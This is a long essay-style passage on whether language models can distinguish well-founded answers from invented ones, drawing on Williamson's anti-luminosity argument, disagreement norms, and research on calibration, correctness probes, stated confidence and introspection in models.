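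Two answers can differ in justification even if a model can't tell them apart. Williamson argues for this in *Knowledge First* with a series similar to this one. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and can't tell any of them from the next. If answers it can't tell apart were always equally justified, all 1,000 would be equally justified, yet the model might easily tell the first from the last. Avoiding this result requires retreating to the weaker principle that justification is the same when appearances are *exactly* the same. That principle would make the Waterloo and treaty answers equally justified only if they didn't differ at all from the model's perspective.

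### Whether a norm has to be usable

The obvious complaint about the Knowledge Disagreement Norm is that people can't use it, because at least one party to any disagreement lacks knowledge and often neither can tell which one does. The complaint rests on the demand that a rule for forming beliefs is usable only if people following it can tell whether they are in the circumstances it mentions. Srinivasan quotes James Pryor's statement of this demand, though Pryor doesn't endorse it.

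Defenders of the norm reply that no interesting rule fully meets this demand. An agent told to retract any answer in which its confidence is below 70% may be unable to tell that it is below 70% when it is 69.9%, even though this instruction looks easier to follow than one to retract whatever it doesn't know. Changing the instruction to "retract it if you *know* that your confidence is below 70%" doesn't help, because people don't always know what they know. Calibrationism has the same problem, since an agent can misjudge how reliable its evidence suggests it is. If calibrationism is more usable than the Knowledge Disagreement Norm, it must be because people can tell more often whether they are following it.

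Other norms for disagreement are no easier to use. *Disagreement and epistemic improvement* (Broncano-Berrocal and Simion 2021) proposes that someone who faces disagreement, from a peer or anyone else, should either improve the epistemic properties of their attitude or hold steadfast. But telling whether a change would be an improvement can be as hard as telling whether one knows.

Srinivasan also argues that a norm can guide people who can't always tell whether they are following it. For example, a rule for Passover might require hosts to set one more place than there will be guests. Hosts can use this rule, even though a guest may unexpectedly not come. A rule can be useful even to people who are never sure they are following it. Suppose people with lottery tickets ought to buy a Ferrari today if and only if their ticket will win tomorrow. They may not know their ticket will lose, but they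 know it probably will, so they can follow the rule fairly well by not buying the car.

A model could use the Knowledge Disagreement Norm in similar ways. If it can usually recognise a well-documented answer, it is like the host, who usually knows how many guests are coming. If it has only a rough idea of the odds, it is like someone with a lottery ticket. But a model that had no indication of which answers were well-founded would be like someone who didn't know whether one ticket in two would win or one in a million. The norm would then give it no guidance, and pointing out that nobody can use any norm perfectly would be no defence.

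Some consequentialists distinguish the criterion that makes an action right from the procedure people should use to decide what to do. Srinivasan quotes John Stuart Mill's remark that telling travellers their destination doesn't forbid them to use landmarks on the way. Similarly, the Knowledge Disagreement Norm could be the criterion for a good response, while the model's procedure was a rule about its internal confidence signal. An agent could still break this rule unknowingly, but it might be able to tell whether it was following the rule much more often than whether it was meeting the norm. Faria's *Gnostic Disagreement Norms* likewise distinguishes which attitude is good in a disagreement from what one ought to do, and answers the second question with a norm about dispositions.

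An agent may also respond to the right facts without applying a rule. Srinivasan mentions that young children and animals can be sensitive to others' suffering, perhaps without thinking that anyone is suffering. An internal confidence signal could guide a model in the same way, even if the model had no self-knowledge.

### Breaking a norm without deserving blame

Srinivasan thinks that people want norms whose conditions we can always detect mainly because of ideas about blame. Kate brings soup to her friend Mary, who has the flu. Kate has no way of knowing that the soup contains an allergen, and it makes Mary worse. If the norm is to do whatever has the best results, Kate has broken it, but she doesn't deserve blame.

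Many philosophers try to prevent such cases by tying norms to the agent's own evidence or beliefs, but this doesn't work if no condition is luminous. Suppose Sandra is justified in believing a claim only if her evidence makes it at least 70% likely. Her evidence makes it 69.9% likely that the butler is guilty. She can't tell that this falls just short, so she believes he is guilty. She too has broken a norm without deserving blame.

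People can also satisfy a norm without deserving credit. Sveta believes that her dreams predict the future, despite overwhelming evidence that they don't. If her dreams are in fact prophetic, her belief that it will snow tomorrow comes from a reliable process, so it satisfies a reliabilist norm. But she was negligent to ignore the evidence that her dreams aren't reliable. Similarly, a model might correctly defend the date of Waterloo simply because it defends every date, right or wrong.

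In their review of *The Epistemology of Disagreement*, Bogardus and Brinkerhoff doubt that we can learn much from this gap between norms and blame. They say Hawthorne and Srinivasan's argument either defeats itself, because it implies that people should accept no norm at all, or raises a problem for everyone "and so no one in particular". The second point seems right, but it also helps defenders of the Knowledge Disagreement Norm, because if people can break every plausible norm blamelessly, this can't be an objection to one norm in particular.

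The review also describes Jonathan Kvanvig's attempt to close the gap. Kvanvig holds that if a drug makes someone reason fallaciously and the inference is fully excusable, it is also rational. If the inference is irrational, having an excuse doesn't make the irrationality excusable. Bogardus and Brinkerhoff find this hard to accept. They suggest that some of the dispute may be verbal, because what someone "ought" to do depends on which facts a speaker has in view. The model ought to give up its treaty date given what the training text contains, but it may be permissible to keep the date given what the model has reason to believe.

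It is doubtful that a language model can deserve blame. If it can't, there is less reason to require that it be able to tell whether it meets a norm, since that requirement is partly meant to protect agents from undeserved blame. But the model still needs guidance. Without it, the model will go on defending invented dates, and excusing the model doesn't help users who rely on those dates.

### What an ideal thinker could tell

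In *Mentalism and Epistemic Transparency*, Smithies tries to limit what Williamson's argument shows. Smithies calls a condition transparent if one is always in a position to know whether or not it obtains, and distinguishes doxastic transparency, which concerns the beliefs thinkers are actually able to form, from epistemic transparency, which concerns what they have justification to believe. Smithies allows that Williamson may have shown that no condition is doxastically transparent, but denies that this rules out epistemic transparency.

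In the example of the cold morning, the argument depends on the assumption that the woman's confidence can't change much from one moment to the next. This limits how well her beliefs respond to her experience, but it needn't limit what her experience gives her reason to believe. An ideally rational thinker with the same experience might respond to every change in it. Smithies argues that experience can be more finely grained than judgement. For example, someone might distinguish two very similar shades of red side by side, yet do no better than chance at identifying either when they appear one after the other.

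Berker offers a different fallback, that some conditions may be "lustrous", meaning that people in them can always justifiably believe that they are, even if they don't always know it. Smithies shows that this becomes a very strong requirement if the condition's absence must be lustrous too. Suppose a model could always justifiably believe that an answer was well-founded when it was, and that it wasn't when it wasn't. If the model ever justifiably believed that an invented date was well-founded, it could also justifiably believe that the same date was not. It could then justifiably believe a contradiction, which Smithies thinks implausible. So if a model's signals are good but fallible, and sometimes justify it in trusting an invented date, it fails even this weaker test.

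What an ideal thinker could tell about a model's answers depends on what counts as the model's evidence. If the training text counts, an ideal thinker could check which documents gave each date and would never confuse Waterloo with the treaty. But Smithies holds that all evidence is transparent, and that plausibly only "non-factive" mental states are transparent. These are states such as *seeming* to see something, which one can be in even if nothing is there. The training text is not such a state, so it would not count as evidence. Smithies adds that perhaps only conscious experiences are transparent. If so, a model without consciousness would have no evidence, and presumably neither of its dates would be justified.

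Smithies' distinction may therefore rescue the internalist idea that reasons are accessible in principle, but it doesn't help the model tell its two answers apart. The model's actual self-knowledge is irrelevant to whether it meets a norm that requires only that an ideal thinker could recognise the justification, but this idealisation doesn't help the norm guide the model.

### Whether people and models are in the same position

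If nobody can always tell whether they meet a norm, people and models are in the same position, but only in a limited sense. A critic can't fairly object that a model sometimes fails to recognise a well-founded answer, because people sometimes fail too. But the critic can still ask how often each fails and how clear the cases are.

The 1,000 questions show how much access can vary. Suppose a model has an internal signal that estimates how likely each answer is to be right, and the estimate is never off by more than a certain margin. To avoid ever calling an answer well-founded when it isn't, the model uses that label only if the estimate is above the 90% line by at least that margin. The table shows how many of the 111 well-founded answers it is then certain to recognise.

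| Largest error in the estimate | Well-founded answers the model is certain to recognise |
|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | 108 of 111 |
| 1 percentage point | 88 of 111 |
| 3 percentage points | 44 of 111 |
| 5 percentage points | 0 of 111 |

In every row, the model may fail to recognise some well-founded answers, and the argument against luminosity gives us reason to expect only that. Yet the first model nearly always recognises them, while the last can't be certain of recognising even its answer about Waterloo. The last model could do better by accepting some mistakes near the line. A model has to balance answers it wrongly gives up against answers it wrongly defends, and a more accurate signal reduces both.

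The running example is much less demanding. If the model only needs to distinguish an answer with a 99.9% chance of being right from one with a 10% chance, it can draw the line at 55% and still sort them correctly when its estimates are off by as much as 40 percentage points. The limit Williamson describes applies to cases close to a boundary, and these two are far from one, so it would not explain a failure to tell Waterloo from the treaty.

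People often do well with questions like these. Someone who has never heard of a treaty usually knows that they haven't, and doesn't offer an exact date. But Eric Schwitzgebel, whom Srinivasan cites, argues from psychological evidence that people know their own emotions and mental images less well than they know the world around them. A model might likewise be poor at describing its internal states in general but good at recognising when it has invented a date, or the reverse.

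The self-knowledge that matters for norms of disagreement is an agent's ability to tell its well-founded answers from its merely fluent ones. If a norm required an agent to do this in clear cases most of the time, many people would meet it on ordinary questions of fact, and a particular model might or might not.

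## Internal signals of uncertainty and the confidence a model states

A model can tell its well-founded answers from its merely fluent ones only if something inside it differs between them. Researchers have looked for such a difference in models' output probabilities and activations, and have compared it with the confidence that models state. Many models contain a signal that separates invented answers from remembered ones, though it separates right answers from wrong ones less well. The confidence these models state reflects only a small part of that signal.

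### Calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. The usual measure is expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, which is 0 for a perfectly calibrated model. A model discriminates if its right answers get higher confidence than its wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Assigning confidence at random gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

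A model can be perfectly calibrated even if its confidence doesn't discriminate at all between right and wrong answers. As *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out, it only has to give every answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy. Suppose three models each give 100 dates, 60 of them correct, and a user objects to all 100. Each model stands by a date only if its confidence in that date is above some threshold.

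| Model | Confidence it gives | AUROC | Right dates it keeps | Wrong dates it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% for every date | 0.5 | All 60 or none | All 40 or none |
| B | 99% for the 60 right dates and 90% for the 40 wrong ones | 1.0 | 60 | 0 |
| C | 75% for 64 dates, 48 of them right, and 33% for the other 36, 12 of them right | 0.7 | 48 | 16 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but it gives every date the same confidence, so no threshold lets it keep some dates and give up others. Model B is far too confident about its wrong dates, but a threshold of 95% separates them perfectly from the right ones. Someone with Model B's test results could also correct its numbers by reading 99% as certainly right and 90% as certainly wrong, but no such correction would help Model A. Model C is calibrated and has an AUROC of 0.7, typical of the results below, but it still keeps 16 wrong dates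 and gives up 12 right ones.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports that the token probabilities of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 implied an average confidence of 97% across 554 decisions, of which only 53% were right. Rescaling the probabilities cut the calibration error from 0.44 to 0.16 but left the AUROC almost unchanged (0.64 before, 0.62 after).

To stand firm selectively, a model therefore needs discrimination, the ability to rank its answers by how likely they are to be correct. Calibration is also useful, because a ranking alone doesn't determine the confidence threshold above which the model should stand firm, but test results can be used to calibrate the model afterwards.

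### How researchers measure a model's uncertainty

The simplest measure is the probability the model gave to the tokens of its answer. If a date consists of three tokens with probabilities of 0.98, 0.99 and 0.99, the date has a probability of about 0.96. The tokens of an invented date might have probabilities of 0.05, 0.12 and 0.2, which multiply to about 0.001. Long answers get low products even when each token is likely, so researchers often average the logarithms of the token probabilities instead.

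Token probability also reflects uncertainty about wording as well as facts, since "18 June 1815" and "June 18, 1815" split the probability of a single answer. Semantic entropy avoids this. An experimenter samples several answers to the same question, groups those that mean the same, and measures how widely the answers are spread across the groups. The simplest form of the measure is −Σ p ln p, where p is each group's share of the samples. The entropy is 0 if ten samples all give the same date and about 2.3 if they give ten different dates.

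Another method is to ask the model to assess its answer. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, showed Anthropic's models a question with a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was true or false, and recorded the probability of the option "True", which they called P(True). Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. It improved when the prompt included worked examples or five of the model's other answers to the same question, and generally with model size. Kadavath and colleagues also note that a model has no explicit way of telling text it wrote from text someone else supplied. P(True) is therefore a fresh assessment of the answer, not a record of how the model produced it.

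In the same work, they trained models to predict from a question alone whether they would answer it correctly. On trivia questions, the AUROC was 0.86. When a model trained only on trivia made predictions about other tasks, the AUROC ranged from 0.93 for arithmetic down to about 0.6 for predicting the last word of a passage and for mathematical word problems. Such a model might have learned how hard a question is for anyone rather than whether it knows the answer itself. To check this, the researchers compared two equally capable models with different training data. Each predicted its own knowledge slightly better than the other's.

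A probe is a simple classifier fitted to a model's activations without changing the model. The experimenter records the activations at a chosen token for many answers, labels each answer right or wrong, and fits the classifier to predict the labels from the activations. A common choice is σ(w·h + b), where h is the list of activations, w is a list of fitted weights, b is a constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. If the classifier also works on questions outside the fitting set, the activations contain information that predicts correctness.

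### Whether the signal tracks recall, obscurity or truth

The clearest evidence about invented answers comes from Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* They tested two open-weight models on 12,293 factual questions and sorted the wrong answers by how the models had produced them. They did this by blocking the flow of information from the subject of the question, such as a person's name, to the place where the model produces its answer. If the output changed a lot, the answer had depended on associations with the subject. For example, a model may give Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace because the two names often occur together. If the output hardly changed, the answer had little to do with the subject, as when a model has no information about a Brenda Johnston and gives Portland as her birthplace.

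A probe on the last token of the question distinguished right answers from errors of the Portland kind with an AUROC of 0.93 in LLaMA-3-8B and 0.92 in Mistral-7B. For errors of the Chicago kind, the AUROC was 0.69 and 0.63. Token probability showed the same pattern in LLaMA, with 0.86 for Portland errors and 0.49, no better than guessing, for Chicago errors. Cheang and colleagues conclude that the activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true.

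The invented treaty date is an error of the Portland kind, so such a signal should detect it. The signal would be less useful if the model gave 18 June 1815, the date of Waterloo, for the Battle of Ligny, which was fought two days earlier. But this limitation matters less for norms about justification than for detecting falsehoods, because a well-founded answer can be wrong. A signal that shows whether an answer was recalled is close to what these norms require, provided that recall is reliable. In LLaMA, right answers outnumbered errors of the Chicago kind by only five to two, so recall as a whole was not very reliable on these questions.

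The signal may also reflect little more than how obscure the question is. In LLaMA, the number of people who viewed the subject's Wikipedia page distinguished right answers from errors of the Portland kind with an AUROC of 0.87, slightly better than token probability. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, raise the same doubt about probes. They trained probes on five small models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family to predict, before a model had answered, whether its sampled answers would disagree with each other. On factual questions the probes usually succeeded in very early layers, but at the layer where they first succeeded, a classifier using only the words in the question did at least as well in nine of eleven cases.

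Later layers seem to add information that the word classifier lacks. In all eleven cases, the best layer's probe beat the word classifier by 0.04 to 0.13 in AUROC, though choosing the best layer after seeing the results inflates the probe's advantage. This extra information is what matters for the dispute, because even an obscure treaty may be well documented.

Even a good signal may not justify standing firm. The model in the earlier example gives famous and invented dates equally often. If it can't tell them apart, it should be only about 6% confident in a date after an objection. If a signal sorts 93% of each kind correctly (an AUROC of 0.93), the model should be about 44% confident in a date the signal marks as remembered. If the signal sorts 99% correctly, the model should be about 84% confident. A graded signal could support the Waterloo date more strongly, since that date might score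 far above the threshold.

### What a correctness probe detects

A probe trained to predict correctness may instead detect something correlated with it, such as the model's own judgement of its answer. Suppose a model endorses 80% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. A probe that detected only endorsement would then predict correctness with an AUROC of 0.8, and an experimenter could easily mistake it for a probe that detected truth.

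Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, tested whether correctness probes are confounded by a model's judgement of its own answers by collecting cases in which that judgement was wrong. Four models with up to 14 billion parameters answered each question eight times, on mathematics and film casts. Lu kept the questions that a model had answered both correctly and incorrectly, chose one correct and one incorrect answer to each, and asked the model in a separate step whether it believed each answer was correct. The analysis included only answers that the model accepted or rejected with at least 70% probability. Lu took the activations from the end of each answer, before the model had seen the request to judge it.

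The test compares right answers that the model rejected with wrong answers that it endorsed. A probe that detects correctness should score the rejected right answers higher, whereas one that detects the model's judgement should score the endorsed wrong answers higher. Lu built a simple probe from the average difference between right and wrong answers, without using the model's judgements, and applied it to the subject it had not been fitted on. In all eight combinations of model and subject, an endorsed wrong answer was more likely than not to outscore a rejected right one, with probabilities between 0.57 and 0.87.

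Lu then separated the effects of self-judgement and correctness. To find a pattern for self-judgement, Lu subtracted the average activations of answers the model rejected from those of answers it endorsed, once among right answers and once among wrong ones, and averaged the two differences. To find a pattern for correctness, Lu subtracted the average for wrong answers from the average for right ones, once among endorsed answers and once among rejected ones, and again averaged the differences. The self-judgement pattern transferred between mathematics and films in both directions, with AUROCs between 0.57 and 0.93. The correctness pattern had AUROCs between 0.17 and 0.44, so it tended to rank wrong answers above right ones in the other subject. The difference between the two patterns remained when Lu controlled for the answers' probability and length, and random patterns didn't reproduce it.

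These results show that a probe's success on ordinary test questions doesn't establish what it has detected. A probe that detects endorsement will give a high score to an invented date that the model endorses. It would also give a high score to Kelly's mistaken colleague, who sincerely endorses the verdict that the proof is unsound. The results don't show that models lack information about correctness. Lu selected confident judgements and questions on which models were inconsistent, and looked only at average differences, so a more complex probe or a larger model might give a different result.

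Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, found a related problem in conversations. He fitted a probe to a model's first answers, kept it fixed, and applied it again after a follow-up message from the user. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's score rose when the model changed to the right answer, but on 79 of 80 questions it also rose when the model repeated a wrong answer after the user simply asked again. The probe apparently now tracked which answer the model was keeping. The result held on new questions only for this model, with some support from Llama-3-8B, so it may not be general.

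A failed probe is no more conclusive than a successful one. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) warns that a probe may fail because of how the experimenter trained it. The paper recommends first planting known signals in the activations to check that the method can find them.

### How closely stated confidence follows the internal signal

Users normally see only what a model says about its confidence. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, compared stated confidence with internal measures in 30 open-weight models on ten tasks. The models answered each question and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. The internal measure was the probability of the chosen option on the eight tasks with fixed answer options, and semantic entropy on the two with free answers.

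On individual questions, the two kinds of confidence were almost unrelated. The average correlation on the tasks with fixed options was 0.135, so one measure accounts for less than 2% of the variation in the other. The correlation was higher, at 0.48, when confidence was averaged over whole tasks. But a model deciding whether to stand by its date for Waterloo needs information about that answer, not about its average confidence on historical questions.

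The calibration error of stated confidence was also larger in models trained to follow instructions (0.29) than in models without this training (0.19). Zhang and colleagues compare stated confidence to a channel that loses information. If a model maps most of its internal states to 9 or 10, nobody can recover the differences between those states from its ratings. They found that adding approval, criticism or even irrelevant remarks to the prompt raised the ratings and weakened their connection with the internal measure. But token probability is also an imperfect measure of a model's uncertainty, so weak agreement alone doesn't show which measure is inaccurate.

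Ghosh and colleagues compared several measures of confidence with actual correctness on 842 questions. Stated confidence had about half the calibration error of agreement between sampled answers, but was only half as good at separating questions by how likely the model was to be right. Much like Model A's, it was well calibrated because it stayed close to the average accuracy. It also depended heavily on how the researchers asked for it. Ratings from 0 to 100 had a correlation of only 0.13 with choices among five verbal labels. When a wrong answer lost two points and a right one earned one, the models declined to answer 27% of the questions on which they had stated at least 90% confidence.

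These were small models, but larger ones have similar problems. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested leading models from six companies and found that 72% of their wrong answers came with a stated confidence of at least 80%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol rated its confidence between 90% and 100% for almost all its answers, while Anthropic's Fable 5 used a wider range of ratings.

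Words such as "probably" might convey a model's confidence better than numbers, even if the model uses them differently from people. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this in 13 models on 11 question sets. They estimated a model's internal confidence in each sentence by sampling further responses and counting how many contradicted it. For each phrase, they then averaged these estimates over all the sentences in which the model used it. If a model's internal confidence averages 70% when it uses "I think", the phrase is informative about that model, whatever it means to people.

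Within one set of questions, a phrase's average internal confidence predicted that of new sentences using the phrase to within about 8 to 16 percentage points. Across different sets, the error rose to between 12 and 29 points, and different phrases tended to have similar averages. For most models, the phrases ranked in much the same order on different tasks, but much of this consistency came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the rank correlation for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27. A user can therefore learn something from whether a model hedges its treaty date at all, but much less from whether it says "probably" or "I think".

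### What goes into a stated confidence

Stated confidence is more than a poor report of token probability. Kumaran and colleagues found a representation of confidence just after the answer in Gemma 3 27B. Activations at that position explained 38% of the variation in the model's confidence ratings, while six measures based on token probability together explained only 10%. Altering these activations changed the ratings, but altering those that produce the answer's first token had no effect. When the researchers stopped the position after the answer from drawing on the answer's tokens, about a fifth of the ratings changed. The model seems to assess how well the finished answer fits the question.

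This looks more like Kelly's recognition than a readout of token probability would, because it is a second assessment directed at the answer. Other results suggest that this assessment is informative. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) reports that activations at this position help predict which errors a model will detect, even after accounting for its stated confidence, and that they also predict which of those errors it can correct. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence in its mathematical answers had an AUROC of 0.50 when it rated its confidence before solving the problem and 0.79 when it did so afterwards. The gains were modest for factual recall, so writing down a date may do little to help a model judge whether it is correct.

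However, the assessment may not be mainly about correctness. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), Kumaran had models answer questions and rate their confidence. Each model later saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". The model had no information about this choice when it gave its rating. In four models that answered without reasoning first, stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones with AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.68, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for token probability. Across all the models, question sets and prompts, stated confidence predicted the later choice better than it predicted correctness, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average.

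Stated confidence could predict a model's choice to answer or withhold better than it predicts correctness simply because the model withholds every answer below some confidence threshold. Stated confidence would then predict the choice almost perfectly, even if it were only a rough estimate of correctness. Kumaran tested this explanation by statistically removing from stated confidence whatever it shared with token probability. The remainder still predicted the choice, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than guessing, at 0.49. If stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, and token probability captured most of its information about correctness, the remainder should have predicted neither.

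The results from the activations were similar. Just after Gemma 4 31B had answered, and before it had seen the options, one probe predicted its choice with an AUROC of 0.94, while another predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.66. Adding to the activations a pattern specifically associated with stated confidence changed how often the model withheld its answers, so the connection is partly causal.

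The separation between the two measures is less clear in models that reason before answering. Their stated confidence still predicted the choice better than it predicted correctness, but in four of seven comparisons it predicted correctness better than token probability did. This may be because a model's uncertainty is spread over its reasoning, so the probabilities of the final tokens leave out much of it. All the models withheld wrong answers more often than right ones, so their commitment was somewhat related to correctness.

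If a model's stated confidence mostly expresses its readiness to stand by an answer, that confidence is a poor reason for standing by it. A model that defends the date it gave for a treaty because it is 95% confident would be defending the date largely because it was already disposed to. Lackey's view requires the confidence to be justified, and readiness to defend an answer does very little to justify confidence in it.

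Stated confidence and token probability may each reflect only part of the information in a model's internal state. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* reports that activations just before the answer explained 39% of the variation in stated confidence and 58% of the variation in rescaled token probability, mostly through separate contributions. But the same activations separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.59, so reporting that state more accurately would not by itself have given the model a reliable guide to correctness.

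### What a signal that only an experimenter can read gives the model

A probe depends on the experimenter's knowledge as well as the model's activations. The experimenter fits the probe's weights using answers already marked right or wrong, and without those weights the activations are just a long list of numbers. Similarly, a patient's blood may contain signs of an illness that the patient can't feel and only a laboratory can interpret.

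Information can be present in a model without affecting its answer. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) describes a task in which a model had to choose between many competing values. When the model gave the wrong value, a probe still recovered the right one 74% of the time, against about 2% by chance. Kumaran and colleagues similarly found information about correctness at positions where altering the activations didn't change the stated confidence. A signal that no later step uses can't guide the model, and it would be odd to say that the model recognises anything by having it. To show that a signal guides the model, an experimenter has to change the signal and observe a change in what the model does.

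A signal that the model does not use still matters to the philosophical dispute. The strongest form of the sceptical argument assumes that the two dates are alike in every respect inside the model, which is false if a probe can separate them. Internalists could then cite this difference if they count every internal state as part of the model's perspective, but not if they require the model to be able to find the difference by reflection. Similarly, Cohen's Ann would be no better off if her evidence differed from Ben's only in a brain state that a scanner could detect.

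Developers can also use the signal in training. When Cheang and colleagues trained LLaMA to decline questions on which it had made errors of the Portland kind, it declined 82% of new questions of that kind, but also about 30% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. When they trained it on errors of the Chicago kind, it declined only 33% of new ones, presumably because their activations were too similar to those of right answers.

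Alternatively, an operator could run a probe during the conversation and insert its score into the text. The model would have the kind of evidence conciliationists ask for, because the probe's record on other questions doesn't depend on whether 14 March 1834 is the right date. If the operator also supplied that record, the model could work out how much confidence to keep after an objection. But it would have this information about itself only because someone else had measured it. Without the probe, it would have to rely on however its later computation uses the signal.

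## Whether a model can read its own signals and use them when challenged

In most conversations nobody is running a probe, so an internal signal helps a model only if the model's own computation uses it. The claim that a model "knows when it is guessing" may mean that its internal states contain information about its answers that outsiders lack, which researchers call privileged information. It may also mean that this information causes the model's reports about itself, or that it guides the model's behavior, such as whether it withholds or defends an answer.

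Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others. A model might correctly report that its treaty date is a guess, but base that report only on the question's mention of minor German states, which any reader could have noticed.

### Information that other models lack

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's own activations predict its correctness better than another model's do. They gave the same questions to Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B and recorded each model's activations at the end of the question, before it answered. They trained probes to predict whether Llama, for example, would answer correctly, using either Llama's own activations or another model's. If Llama's activations contain private information about whether it will answer correctly, the probe that uses them should be more accurate.

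Across all the questions, only Gemma's own activations predicted its correctness better than another model's did on factual questions, and no model's own activations had this advantage in mathematics. But on average two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones, and this agreement can hide private information. If Gemma's activations revealed only which questions Gemma would answer correctly, a probe that used them to predict Llama's results on the factual questions would still be right about 80% of the time. A question that every model can answer, such as the date of Waterloo, or that no model can answer, can't show whether Llama's activations contain anything about Llama in particular.

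Ashuach and colleagues therefore kept the same probes but scored them only on questions that one model answered correctly and the other incorrectly. On factual questions, a model's own activations now predicted its correctness better than the other model's did in all nine combinations of model and question set. In mathematics they still had no advantage, perhaps because difficulty depends more on the problem than on the model solving it. The factual advantage was missing in the early layers and grew through the later ones, as expected if it arises while the model retrieves a fact from memory.

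The advantage is small. When the researchers added a larger model, Qwen-3-32B, the difference in AUROC averaged over layers was never more than 0.034. The published figures imply that a model's own activations reached only about 0.5 to 0.6 on these questions, little better than guessing. Part of the difference may arise because the other model's activations mislead the probe. When the two models disagree, anything those activations reveal about the other model's own success points the wrong way. But this too would mean that activations contain information specific to one model. The result therefore supports a modest form of the first claim for factual memory. A model would need private information to recognise the one obscure treaty whose date it happened to learn, but hardly any to predict that it will do better on Waterloo than on an obscure treaty.

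### Predicting its own answers

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether models can report private information by asking them to predict their own answers. In one task, the model sees the start of a sentence and predicts the second character of its own continuation. In another, it sees a sequence of numbers and predicts whether it would continue with an even or an odd one. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 70B on facts about its own behaviour, and trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on the same facts about Llama. On new tasks, Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, did so 31.8% of the time. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6% of the time.

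More training data did not close the gap. In another test, the researchers trained GPT-4o to answer more like Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without showing it any predictions about its new behaviour. Its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time, so it seems to have relied on more than a memorised description of itself.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that a model may predict itself better than another model predicts it because the two differ in their training data or in what they learn easily. Binder and colleagues tested pairs in both directions, which ruled out the explanation that one model is better at prediction overall. It is less clear that they ruled out each model finding its own style of answer easier to learn. The models also needed the special training, since before it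 they did about as well as always guessing the most common answer.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that Llama may have privileged access here but doubt that it is introspecting. The model could work out what it would say and then read off the second character, as Binder and colleagues also suggest. A person can find the second letter of the French capital by thinking "Paris", without examining their own thinking. Singh and colleagues reserve introspection in the strong sense for what they call second-order computation, in which a system represents something about one of its own representations, such as that it produced an answer by guessing.

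Norms for disagreement may not need anything so demanding. If a model could simulate answering the treaty question several times and found that the date kept changing, it would have a good reason to abandon the date. But this would take more than Llama and GPT-4o managed. They failed to predict features of their longer responses, such as the main character of a story they would write.

### Noticing a change inside the model

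Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested reports about internal states more directly in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026, first released in 2025). Lindsey told models that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into their activations, and on some trials he did so by adding a pattern associated with a concept. When the concept was text in capital letters, Claude Opus 4.1 immediately reported what seemed to be an injected thought and correctly linked it to capitalized text. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time when the pattern was injected at the best layer and strength. Some other models succeeded less often.

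The injection doesn't change the text the model reads, so a correct report has to depend on the model's internal state. Singh and colleagues accept this but point out that every injection both alters the activations and puts the model in an unusual state, and the report might depend only on the state being unusual. To separate the two, they added trials in which they left the activations alone but used the prompt to tell the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had shown the same pattern as Claude in the original test, often classed these trials as injections too. When the researchers let the models answer that someone had manipulated the text, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly reported that nothing had happened.

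Singh and colleagues conclude that models' reports of detecting an injection may reflect a general sensitivity to anything irregular. They couldn't test the Claude models that Lindsey used, so Claude might have told the two kinds of trial apart. They report that Lederman and Mahowald independently found that models can detect an injection without being able to identify the injected concept.

They also criticise another kind of test, which asks a model to predict labels that researchers have derived from its activations. In one version, the labels describe how strongly a model sticks to a fact it has learned, such as that Paris is the capital of France, when a document names Rome instead. A model would need similar information about itself when a user contradicts it. Llama 3 70B chose the correct label from three options 46% of the time. A simple classifier given only the vectors for "France"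 and "Rome", before the model had processed them, was right 50% of the time. The model could therefore have reached its score without access to its internal state, perhaps by responding to how common the names are.

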